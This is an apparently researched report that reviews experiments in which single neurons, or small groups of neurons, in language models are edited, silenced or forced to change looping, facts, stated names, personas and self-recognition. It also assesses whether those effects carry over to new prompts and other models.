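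In E2B, the smallest of the four models studied, inverting a single MLP neuron eliminated the loops on the original set of prompts and random seeds. It also lowered benchmark performance, though changing two neurons instead lowered it less. The larger models needed larger edits, which reduced the failures but did not necessarily eliminate them. In the 26-billion-parameter model, which sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts, the edit suppressed whole experts.

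This is the clearest case in this report of a lasting change to one existing neuron that visibly alters a model's output. It is only indirectly relevant to stored facts. A model that stops looping may list more correct names, but the inverted neuron didn't supply them.

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 blog post by Takehi and colleagues at MIT, describes another repair of this kind that used far more neurons. A leading language model examined the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, found a cause of looping in that model's reasoning and changed 64 write vectors in each of two layers, or 128 neurons in total. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit did not target a fact or a name. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found with gradients also stop such loops in a small model.

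Language models are not yet reliable at reading or changing the weights of other networks. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested them on 42 such tasks. The best agents could write small working control programs directly as weights, but they could not patch language models.

### Random edits of equal size

Koltcov and colleagues point out that the *Sparks* experiment had no comparison with random edits of the same size. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the particular change, since almost any disturbance to those layers might get a model out of a loop.

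In one study, an AI agent edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to improve its answers to differential equations, and the results were compared with those of random edits. Answers were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a written answer matches a reference. One of the agent's edits changed 64 write vectors and raised the score on second-order equations from 0.461 to 0.590. Edits of the same size to random neurons in the same layers gave 0.463 to 0.468, and random changes to the agent's chosen neurons gave 0.457. The direction of the change therefore mattered, not just its size.

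The edit raised the score by making the model format its formulas like the reference answers, but a separate check showed that the share of correct math solutions fell from 88% to 80%. A fact edit could mislead in a similar way, for example if it raised the score of "Rome" by making the model name cities more often.

The agent's other two runs produced similar gains from edits in different places. One changed the stored vectors of two tokens. The other changed 85 write vectors in the last layer, after training a detector on those neurons' activations to recognise when the model chooses a bracket style. This is further evidence that an edit can work in a place that isn't responsible for the original behaviour.

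A random change of direction is a weak control for a claim about one neuron. This model's residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, so a random vector typically has only 1/√1,536 of its length, or 2.6%, along any given direction. A random Δ will therefore have about a fortieth of the direct effect of a Δ fitted to the target answer. The comparison rules out general disruption as the explanation, but any neuron with a fitted write vector would pass it.

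A stricter control gives other neurons the same training, as Pan and colleagues did with their random neurons. It also limits the length of Δ equally for every neuron, since a long enough change can make up for a weak activation. If training the chosen neuron produces the new answer within that limit and training equally active neurons in the same layer doesn't, the choice of neuron matters. If training works for all of them, the experiment has measured only how easily a neuron can be trained to produce the answer.

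## What single neurons do to a model's account of itself

An intervention can change a model's stated name, its stated maker or its claim to be an AI without changing the others. For example, a Google model that answers "My name is Bard. I am a large language model, trained by Google" gives the wrong name but correctly says that it is a language model trained by Google.

A model may be unusually likely to give another chatbot's name as its own, because the web is full of text in which other chatbots introduce themselves. To judge whether an edit caused a wrong name, we therefore need to know how often the unedited model gets its name wrong.

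### How often models misname themselves

A 2026 survey tested 102 models with 32 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "What is your name?" and "Introduce yourself", with no instructions beforehand. Thirty-eight models identified themselves as a different model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only when prompted in Chinese.

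In a second survey, 190 models answered eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. About 8% of the answers misnamed the model. About 60% of models made this mistake at least once, but the median model made it in under 1% of its answers, so a minority of models made most of the errors. Qwen2.5 models often misnamed themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

Suppose an experimenter edits 20 neurons one at a time and samples one answer after each edit. If the unedited model misnames itself 8% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong name is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%, even if no edit has any effect. At a rate of 1%, the chance is still 18%. Always taking the most probable token removes this randomness, but the answer still depends on the question's wording and language.

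The second survey also asked models "Are you X?", using both real rivals and three invented names, to see how readily they agree with leading questions. Someone who edits a neuron and then asks "Are you Bard?" needs the same baseline.

### Removing the name from Gemma 4

DEJAN AI's *Finding Bard Inside Google's Gemma 4* is the most detailed search for the neurons behind the name a model gives itself. The agency studied Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight model that answers "What is your name?" with "My name is Gemma 4." The model has 35 layers, with 6,144 MLP neurons in each of the first 15 and 12,288 in each of the rest.

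The first step was to zero each layer's attention output, each layer's MLP output and each whole layer, in 105 separate tests. The model still gave its name in most of them. It stopped doing so when the MLP output of layer 5, 6, 8, 13, 15 or 23 was zeroed, but not when the attention output of those same layers was zeroed. Without the MLP output of layer 5, the model answered that it had no personal name and was a large language model.

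Removing any one of the six MLPs is enough to make the model lose the name. This fits better with a process of several steps that must all work, or with the name having such a small lead over other answers that any one removal eliminates it. It fits less well with DEJAN AI's description of each MLP as carrying the name individually, because if each held a complete copy, the remaining five could still supply it.

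The agency then zeroed each of layer 5's 6,144 neurons individually, and none of the outputs changed. Zeroing the 50 most active neurons together didn't change the name, and zeroing the 1,000 most active, about a sixth of the layer, produced exactly the original text.

This null result for removal is clean but narrow. The sweep compared texts, not probabilities, so it would have missed a neuron whose removal made "Gemma" less likely without changing the answer. It also covered fewer than 2% of the model's neurons, and perhaps not the most promising ones. When DEJAN AI scored neurons throughout the model by activation times gradient, the top contributors were in layers 8 to 34.

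One neuron in layer 33 is the obvious candidate for a single-neuron effect on the model's name. More than half the length of its write vector points along the stored vector for "Gemma", so its direct effect on that token should be large whenever it is active. However, the published results don't include tests of removing the neuron or forcing its activation.

### Finding a set of neurons that matter together

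To find neurons that matter only in combination, DEJAN AI used delta debugging, which comes from software testing. In its standard form it works like this:

1. Start with a set whose removal produces the effect, here all 6,144 neurons in layer 5.
2. Split the set into two parts and silence each part alone. If the name disappears, keep that part and discard the rest.
3. If no part is enough, leave out one part at a time and silence all the others. If the name still disappears, discard the part left out.
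4. If that fails too, split the set into smaller parts and try again.
5. Stop when the parts are single neurons and none can be discarded.

In an invented example with eight neurons, suppose the name disappears only when 3 and 6 are both silent. Silencing neurons 1 to 4 does nothing, and neither does silencing 5 to 8. The search then splits the neurons into four adjacent pairs. Silencing any one of these pairs is not enough, but silencing every neuron except 1 and 2 makes the name disappear, which rules out 1 and 2. The search rules out 7 and 8 in the same way, then 4 and 5 one at a time, leaving only 3 and 6. Silencing each of the eight neurons individually would not have found them.

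In a trial run with an artificial cause, the search found three planted neurons among 6,144 in 129 tests. On the real model, the search took 77,250 tests, each of which generated an answer and checked it for the word "Gemma". It made 255 reductions and stopped at 680 neurons, 11% of the layer. With these silenced, the model answered "My name is Large Language Model."

A set like this is minimal, meaning that restoring any one of its 680 neurons brings "Gemma" back. So once any 679 of them are silent, silencing the last one changes the stated name. Neurons that had no visible effect in the sweep can each change the name when the lead of "Gemma" is close to zero, as one would expect if each adds a little to that lead.

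These contributions can't be spread evenly over the layer, since silencing the 1,000 most active neurons did nothing. Delta debugging found one set of 680 neurons that it couldn't reduce further, but there may be smaller sets, or others of the same size that share few members with it. So 680 isn't a count of the neurons that store the name. The 680 neurons form 104 runs of consecutive numbers, perhaps only because the search discards neurons in consecutive blocks. DEJAN AI suggests repeating the search with the neurons in shuffled order, which would also show how much two minimal sets overlap.

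The need for many neurons extends beyond names. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons.

### Is "Bard" underneath "Gemma"?

Of the 255 successively smaller sets, 30 made the model call itself Bard, the name of Google's chatbot until Google renamed it Gemini in February 2024. DEJAN AI concludes that the new identity was written over older ones, which remain beneath it "like sediment". In a video about the study, it makes the stronger claim that retired identities are "never truly erased".

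The order of the answers doesn't fit this picture well.

| Neurons silenced in layer 5 | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Gemma 4 |
| Any single neuron | Gemma 4 |
| The 1,000 most active | Gemma 4 |
| The final set of 680 | "Large Language Model" |
| 30 sets of 2,016 to about 5,400 | Bard |
| All 6,144 | No personal name |

Silencing 680 neurons in layer 5, the smallest set found that removes "Gemma", produced the generic answer. Bard appeared only when at least 2,016 were silenced. If Bard lay directly under Gemma, the smallest set should have exposed it. DEJAN AI treats the 680-neuron result as the deepest level, reached after Bard, but the search silences fewer neurons as it goes, so more of layer 5 is working by the end.

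The 30 sets are also much weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments would be. Each set in the search is a subset of the one before it, so neighbouring sets may differ by only a few neurons. The other 225 sets removed "Gemma" without producing "Bard". The search also had no random sets of the same size for comparison, so it's unknown whether silencing 3,000 random neurons in layer 5 would often produce "Bard".

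A simpler explanation is that "Bard" is just a likely continuation. This doesn't require an older identity that later training covered up. Once the push towards "Gemma" is weak enough, a model that has begun "My name is" still has to write something, and Google's chatbot often gave its name as "Bard". DEJAN AI itself proposes that the fallback names reflect how often each one appears in first-person statements on the web. This would explain why "Gemini" never appeared in the saved outputs, although it is the newer and more prominent name.

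The agency's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash supports this reading. Asked for its name in a single word, with no neurons removed, the model gave "Bard" a probability of 0.992. "ChatGPT" came second at 0.0024, and "Bing" was further down the list. Gemini was never ChatGPT or Bing, so a name can be among a model's candidates without being a former identity. The same measurement on the intact Gemma 4, right after "My name is", would show whether "Bard" was already in second place. Showing that Gemma 4 once called itself Bard and then learned otherwise would require copies of the model saved during training.

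### Forcing each neuron in Qwen3-8B

DEJAN AI did not force or rewrite any neuron, and does not say whether Gemma 4 has the extra normalisation that limits forced neurons in Gemma-2 and Gemma-3. The largest forcing experiment is Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library*, which covers all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B. This model normally answers "Who are you?" by saying that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud.

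The experiment added each neuron's write vector to the residual stream after the neuron's layer, once in the positive direction and once in the negative. The added vector was initially 1.25 times as long as the typical stream vector at that layer. If the reply was incoherent, the experiment reduced this multiple to 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and the library kept the coherent reply from the largest multiple. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies into categories.

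Forcing one neuron can change what a model states about itself, including whether it is an AI. Qwen3-8B claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7 was raised. This count excludes replies in which the model claimed to be a different AI assistant, so it doesn't measure how often the model changed its stated name or maker.

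The doses were very large, and few neurons come close to such values in ordinary text. In Liu's terms, they correspond to alignments between 0.45 and 0.78, while the neuron that switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese needed about 0.3. The experiment generated 1,891,603 replies including retries, so at least 38% of the pushes produced incoherent replies at the first dose.

The number of successes also counts against reading them as a map of where Qwen3-8B stores its identity. Even if every neuron involved worked in both directions, at least 17,110 different neurons can make the model deny being an AI, and it's hard to believe that each of them normally helps maintain its identity as Qwen. More likely, many of the write vectors introduce a topic, and the model responds to a question beginning "Who are you" by adopting a character related to that topic. A neuron that promotes words about disease would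 then make the model claim to be a virus here, but say something else about disease in reply to another question. The library used only one question, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

The library has no results from control pushes of the same length in random directions, and no human has checked the labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies change when only the grouping of the prompts changes, but the effects mostly repeat. When the experiment reran 580 clear personas under three groupings, 536 reproduced.

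In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen repeated the procedure on Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. Breen first sampled 400 random neurons, ten from each layer, then concentrated on promising layers in later rounds. Pushing single neurons produced replies from characters such as a water-hen and an Egyptian sin-cleanser. But Talkie, unlike Qwen3-8B, has no stable answer about its identity, and it often answers as a historical person or a member of some profession without any push. Breen therefore ran unmodified controls with every batch and warns that a count of personas doesn't measure the effect of the intervention.

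No published experiment appears to have changed a model's stated name, its stated maker or its claim to be an AI by rewriting one existing neuron. DEJAN AI expects that editing the write vectors that favour "Gemma" would permanently rename the model, but hasn't tried it. Judging by the edits to facts, this would probably change the answer to the trained question but reveal little about where the old name came from. A harder test would be whether the renamed model also gives the new name in Japanese, or when asked which company's assistant it is.

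### A neuron that makes a character more distant

A model also presents itself through its manner. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to steer how warm or guarded a fictional texting partner called Sam is, with better controls than the persona experiments had.

The first tests used four published recipes for giving a model a character by forcing one neuron. None produced the intended guarded but warm style. "Partner" inserted words like "partner", "Sleepy" added mentions of sleep, "Second Guesser" echoed the prompt or dropped the role, and "Secret obsession" produced repetitive nonsense. At least two of these neurons seem to add a topic rather than a personality, and the same is plausible for many entries in the persona library.

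To find a better candidate, Chawla and Dhiman wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and fed both to Qwen3.5-4B. They ranked neurons by the average difference in activation between guarded and eager replies, multiplied by the length of the neuron's write vector. After some trial and error, they chose neuron 7515 of layer 9. They then pushed it with additions 0.3 times the typical length of the residual stream, smaller than any in the library.

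Three language models rated the replies for distance, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (holding back), without being told which intervention had produced them. On nine new prompts, pushing the neuron raised the average rating from 1.08–1.17 to 2.58–2.96, depending on the rater. When three random neurons from the same layer were pushed equally hard, the averages were 1.17–2.00. In conversations where the push changed direction between messages, the raters detected the planned change of mood in 18 to 21 of 24 cases, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron on the same schedule.

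So the neuron's direction matters as well as the size of the push, although three random neurons are a small sample and Chawla and Dhiman chose the neuron and the dose by exploration. A human reader judged many pairs of replies about equally distant, so the change wasn't always obvious. The distant Sam also did worse when asked for 9 times 6. It sometimes replied "Who cares about math" and gave the right answer in only one of three trials, compared with eight of nine for the random neurons.

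The neuron did not control whether the model presented itself as a person. With the first version of the prompt, the model sometimes dropped the role of Sam and called itself an AI. It did this less often with a firmer prompt stating that Sam is a real human and not an assistant.

### Personality and self-recognition

Methods that aim to change a model's personality broadly and reliably use far more neurons. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B answer questions in opposing roles, such as extravert and introvert. They counted a neuron as related to the trait if the share of tokens on which it was active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two roles. About 20,000 neurons per trait qualified, over 4% of the model's total.

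To make the model extraverted, the researchers raised the activations of neurons on the extravert side in proportion to their usual high values and blocked positive activations on the introvert side. Across five traits, this method scored an average of 9.43 out of 10, compared with 8.39 for a one-adjective instruction, 9.43 for a detailed description of the personality and 9.61 for further training. Changing more neurons strengthened the trait but made the text less fluent.

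Many of those neurons may be unnecessary. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive control of personality, with much less damage to reasoning, from changing 0.5% of neurons, which is still about 2,300 in a model the size of LLaMA-3-8B. Neither method looks for the smallest set that works, so these totals don't prove that a trait needs thousands of neurons. Making small changes to many neurons does avoid the extreme change required when forcing only one. Single write vectors can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected by what they detect and what they write steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

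A model can also be wrong about which messages in a conversation are its own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in the model's own turn, the user's turn or the system instructions, changing only the markers around it, and asked each model who wrote it. Seven of 25 open-weight models recognised their own messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere.

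In each layer, Li and colleagues found the eight directions along which a message in the model's turn differs most from the same message in the user's turn. Along those directions only, they replaced the values for the model's message with those for the user's version. Across six models, one tested in two modes, the rate of "you" fell to at most 0.07. The reverse edit made the models more likely to claim users' messages as their own, though in some cases only slightly.

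Eight random directions per layer changed the rate by at most 0.15, compared with at least 0.17 for the fitted ones. After every edit, the models still answered at least 93% of unrelated questions correctly. The experiments on names lack these controls. But the edits to Qwen3.8-27B used eight directions in each of its 64 layers, 512 in all, whereas one neuron writes along a single direction in a single layer.

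## How far an effect carries to other prompts and models

An intervention on one neuron may change a model's answer to one question but do nothing when someone asks the same question in other words. Suppose that rewriting a neuron makes a model answer "Rome" to "What is the capital of France?" An experimenter can vary the test in several ways, and each gives different information about the neuron:

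- New wording, such as "France's capital city is". If the model still answers "Rome", the neuron responds to more than one phrase.
- Another language. If the edit also works on a Japanese question, the neuron probably responds to something more abstract than English words.
- Another relation of the same subject, such as France's currency. An edit to one fact should leave this answer alone, while reversing an entity cell should disturb it.
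- The reversed question, "Rome is the capital of which country?" Failure here is hard to interpret, because a model may store the two directions of a fact separately.
- A question with a further step, such as which river flows through the capital of France. "The Tiber" would suggest that the model reasons with the new answer.
- A longer answer. A model that writes "Rome" in its first sentence may return to Paris in its third.
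- A fine-tuned version of the model. If the neuron has the same effect there, the extra training left its role intact.
- A separately trained model. Neuron numbers have no common meaning across such models, so one can only test whether the same search finds a neuron with a similar effect.

### Picking a number in new words

Huang and Liu ran the most careful test of new wordings. They studied which number a model picks from a range when any number is a valid answer, so their results are only indirect evidence about facts. They wrote 20 new versions of a request for a number between 1 and 40, kept those the model answered with a plain number, and sampled 32 replies to each.

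| Model | Neuron set to zero | Wordings kept | Replies of 17, unmodified | Replies of 17, neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | L29:8172 | 16 | 2% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | L29:8172 | 17 | 0% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | L29:385 | 20 | 15% | 95% |

The effect is large even allowing for the small number of wordings. In Qwen3-4B, the 95% interval for the increase is 56 to 92 percentage points. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect in any of the three models.

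Huang and Liu's earlier measurements suggest that the usual negative activation of L29:8172 favours numbers starting with 2 or 3 over those starting with 1. Setting the neuron to zero removes this effect, and the rest of the network then favours 17, so it would be a mistake to call L29:8172 a neuron for 17. In two examples Huang and Liu examined closely, the answer changed from 23 to 17.

This would explain why the effect carries to new wordings more easily than to new ranges. On 12 older prompts, zeroing the neuron always raised the log-odds of 17 over 15 when the range was 1 to 40 (by a median of 1.46) and always lowered them when the range was 1 to 30 (by a median of 1.47). The neuron's starting activation and the text before the answer also differed between the two ranges, so the range may not be the only cause of the reversal.

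The 77% was measured on a range used in selecting the neuron. None of the three models met every criterion that Huang and Liu had set in advance. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing the neuron changed the answer for 1 to 20 from 13 to 5, when it should have had no effect. In the Instruct model, the probability of 17 rose by 0.28 for the range 1 to 35, by 0.03 for 1 to 38 and not at all for 1 to 45. In Qwen3-8B, some of the new ranges already favoured 17, so the intervention could change little. The search also covered Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, but no single neuron passed in either.

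### A push can carry over when the answer doesn't change

In a later experiment, Huang and Liu asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 30, using 18 different prompts. On each prompt, they added 1.82 to the same neuron's activation just before the model gave its number. The log-odds of 17 over 15 fell on all 18 prompts, by 0.28 on average, but the most probable number changed on only one.

On the prompt where it changed, the gap between 17 and 15 was unusually small before the edit, at 0.39. The median gap across the 18 prompts was 19.8. If the effect grew in proportion to the push, closing the median gap would take a push about 70 times as large, which would probably ruin the text before it closed the gap.

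When the prompt was reworded, the push reduced 17's initial lead by only 3.3%, so the neuron still had an effect but did not change the answer.

It's useful to report changed answers separately from shifts in the expected direction. Of the 18 prompts, all showed a shift in the expected direction, but the answer changed on only one. The shifts are better evidence about what the neuron does, but a user would notice the changed answers.

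The model's unmodified answer may also change with the wording. In a further check, Huang and Liu wrote 12 new wordings and planned to intervene only where Qwen3-4B answered 17 without intervention. It answered 17 on one wording, 15 on five, and other numbers on three, and it gave no answer within 80 tokens on the remaining three. On the wording that produced 17, the intervention lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit from 5.85 to 5.44, and the answer stayed at 17.

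Formatting also matters. In an earlier comparison with six fixed questions, adding an empty "thinking" block to the chat format raised the average probability of 17 from 0.28 to 0.85. Testing an edit under a new format therefore requires running the unmodified model under that format too, because a change caused by the format could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the neuron.

Huang and Liu also tested whether the neuron accounts for differences in answers between prompts when there is no intervention. For example, asking for a number with equal probability gives a very different distribution of answers from just asking for a number. They copied the neuron's activation from one kind of prompt into the other and measured how far the answers moved towards the other prompt's distribution, where 1 is a complete match. The three models scored between 0.001 and 0.017. In a similar test on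 Qwen3-4B, copying the whole residual stream at layer 29 scored 0.42, while copying the neuron alone scored −0.06, a slight move in the wrong direction. Intervening on the neuron can evidently change the choice of number, but the neuron contributes little to how the model responds to these instructions.

### Lasting through a longer answer

The change from 17 to 15 also shows that an intervention can affect text written after it has ended. Huang and Liu removed the push before the model processed the first digit, which was 1 with or without the push. The text up to that point was therefore identical, but the second digit still changed from 7 to 5.

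The effect reached the second digit through the model's cache, where every attention layer stores vectors called keys and values for each token. The model uses these vectors when it processes later tokens. The push in layer 29 changed the stored vectors in layers 30 to 35 at the token before the answer. Huang and Liu restored the original vectors in layers 32 and 33 only, which undid about 68% of the shift and returned the answer to 17.

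A brief push can therefore change a later answer without changing the words written before it. This example covers only one more token, so it doesn't show how long such an effect lasts.

A single short answer can also miss text that a model produces when its output is sampled. Hakimi and colleagues compared their method, which made up to five changes to write vectors per passage, with an older editing method called REVS, which made about 376 changes. When OLMo-7B always took the most probable token, it still reproduced 14.5% of the passages after their edits and 12.6% after REVS. When they counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs matched it, the figures were 24.5% and 32.0%, so REVS looked better only on the first measure. Similarly, a model that no longer gives its old name in its most probable reply might still give it in one reply out of 20.

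### How one asks can determine which neurons matter

Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored highly across many wordings of a fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, examined how much the neurons found for different wordings overlap in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. For each fact, they computed

consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

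Suppose three wordings give the sets {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {E, F}. Only A appears in more than one set, and there are six distinct neurons in all, so the consistency is 1/6, or 0.17.

The researchers classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold. Three attribution methods all classed the same 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA-2 and 77% in LLaMA-3. A threshold set automatically from the data gave 53%, 70% and 70%, so the share depends on the threshold. Even LLaMA-3's "consistent" facts had low overlap, with an average score between 0.16 and 0.19 under the fixed threshold.

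Chen and colleagues then erased facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA-3, zeroing the neurons found for one wording gave a success score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

Erasing the neurons found for any wording raised the success score on other wordings of inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also did much more damage. Perplexity rose by 105%, and the score for leaving unrelated answers alone fell from 0.90 to 0.50. Choosing neurons that scored consistently high across wordings worked better overall, with a lower success score of 0.30 on other wordings but only a 9% rise in perplexity.

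Chen and colleagues call their alternative "query localization": the wording of the question determines which neurons help produce the answer, and attention selects them. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for one wording, the neurons found for that wording became less active, while the activations of neurons found for other wordings barely changed.

Part of the low overlap may come from the scoring methods, which are all variants of integrated gradients and could share the same errors. But the scores are probably not just noise, since erasing the neurons did affect the model's responses to the wording used to find them. So for most facts in LLaMA-3, a neuron found with one prompt is a poor guide to what the model uses when the question is worded differently.

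This is compatible with Yona and colleagues' finding that entity cells are the same across misspellings and acronyms. In a model that processes text from left to right, nothing after a name can affect a neuron's activation at the name. For example, the neurons at "France" have exactly the same activations in "France has its capital in" and "France has its seat of government in". The neurons that combine the name with the rest of the question act later in the prompt, and their activations can depend on every word up to that point.

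Differences in wording also complicate tests across languages. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) criticises an earlier search for neurons shared between languages because it used only one prompt per fact. If two English wordings of a fact often lead to different neurons, a difference between an English prompt and a Chinese one may be due to wording rather than language. The paper proposes using several wordings in each language.

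The entity cell for Paris is less of an exception than it appears. Yona and colleagues changed the script of the name within an English prompt and checked which neuron responded. They did not test whether suppressing that neuron affects answers to questions written entirely in another language.

### Questions that need two facts

To answer a question such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", a model must first identify General Motors. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) reports an early test of whether neurons found with direct questions also matter in two-step questions like this one. The researchers wrote 4,550 such questions and used those for which the model knew both facts separately.

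The neurons' average activations were 8% to 13% lower than on the direct questions when the models answered without written reasoning, and 1% to 17% higher when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. The paper attributes this to models often taking shortcuts when they answer immediately, and retrieving the facts more fully when they write out the steps.

The researchers then zeroed the neurons for both facts on questions the model had answered correctly, and amplified them on questions it had answered incorrectly. In these tests, the model did not write out any reasoning.

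| Model | Correct answers lost: fact neurons zeroed | Correct answers lost: random neurons zeroed | Wrong answers corrected: fact neurons amplified | Wrong answers corrected: random neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 9% | 31% | 3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 64% | 26% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 92% | 4% | 38% | 1% |

These effects are strong and carry over from direct questions to two-step ones. But they come from groups of neurons, not single neurons. The random groups used for comparison were matched to these groups only in size, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the loss is specific to the two facts.

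The lower activations are harder to interpret. The study assumes that the same neurons express a fact in both kinds of question, but Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. If the model uses partly different neurons for the longer question, the original ones would be less active even when the model retrieves the fact correctly.

*ACE* (2025) continued this work in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. It describes multi-step recall as a chain in which query neurons activate value neurons at each step. In this account, the query neurons represent an unnamed intermediate subject or part of the final answer.

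Two-step questions would also be a good test of entity cells. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron for Texas is L3-N4501. The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" doesn't include the word "Texas", so a neuron that responds to the name has no token to respond to. If reversing L3-N4501 changed the answer "Austin" only when the question named Texas, the neuron would serve to recognize the name. If it changed the answer to both questions, the model would seem to use the neuron for the state even when the question doesn't name it.

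### Fine-tuned versions and separately trained models

Fine-tuning seems to leave many neurons' roles unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept nearly all the base model's entity cells, and Huang and Liu's search selected the same neuron in Qwen3-4B and its Instruct-2507 relative. Researchers have to search again in each separately trained model. For example, the top neuron for Obama is L2-N10941 in Qwen2.5-7B but L0-N2883 in Qwen3-8B, where injecting it had only a weak effect.

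Fine-tuning can preserve a behaviour without preserving the components identified for it. Kumar and colleagues studied the tendency of code models to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They compared Python with Rust, C# and PHP in five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, measuring how strongly each model separated Python from the other language at a point where it had to choose one. The separation was larger after instruction tuning in all 15 combinations of model and language, by 12% on average.

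They then searched for a small set of components that could shift a Python prompt towards the other language by more than random sets of the same size. When the search kept 12 candidates, it succeeded in one of the 15 base-model cases and two of the 15 instruction-tuned ones, but never for the same model and language both before and after tuning. In CodeLlama-7B, for example, the MLP block in layer 9 met this criterion for Rust before instruction tuning, but the search found no set that did so afterwards.

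The search was unstable, so it is only weak evidence that tuning had moved the mechanism. Its results for the base models depended heavily on how many candidates it considered, and an earlier version of the study had reached a negative conclusion with 12 candidates. The strong separation also depended on using prompts that ended where the next token had to open a function in one language or the other. On ordinary code, where the next token rarely reveals a choice of language, the search found no successful set in any of ten cases.

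Kumar and colleagues searched attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but a search for single neurons involves the same choices. Huang and Liu kept 20 candidates from the last quarter of the layers. Their failure to find an effective neuron in Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B could mean that no single neuron in those models has a comparable effect, or that the neuron was in an earlier layer or ranked outside the top 20.

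### Which kinds of transfer the main experiments tested

The table lists the kinds of transfer for which the main experiments have results. Many of these experiments changed groups of neurons, so their successes don't show that a single neuron's effect would carry as far.

| Experiment | What it changed | Carried over | Carried weakly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | About four neurons per fact in BERT | Several wordings, which also helped select the neurons | |
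| Chen and colleagues | A group of neurons per wording | Other wordings of consistent facts | Other wordings of most facts in LLaMA-3 |
| *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* | Groups of neurons for two facts | Two-step questions | |
| Yona and colleagues | One entity cell | Other relations of the entity; instruction-tuned version | Most other model families |
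| Huang and Liu | One neuron | New wordings for the range 1 to 40; related Qwen3 models | Several new ranges; the change from 17 to 15 on new wordings; two larger models |
| Liu | One neuron for language choice | 12 prompts; the rest of a long answer | |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Up to five write-vector changes | Most passages under 21 ways of generating text | The advantage over REVS, in three other models |
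| Pan and colleagues | About 20 write vectors | Other names for the subject | Logical consequences and reasoning |
| Wan and colleagues | One added neuron, with new weights for each question | Most rephrased questions | Many rephrased questions with 10,000 facts |
| DEJAN AI | Each neuron in one layer, removed singly | | No effect on the stated name to carry over |
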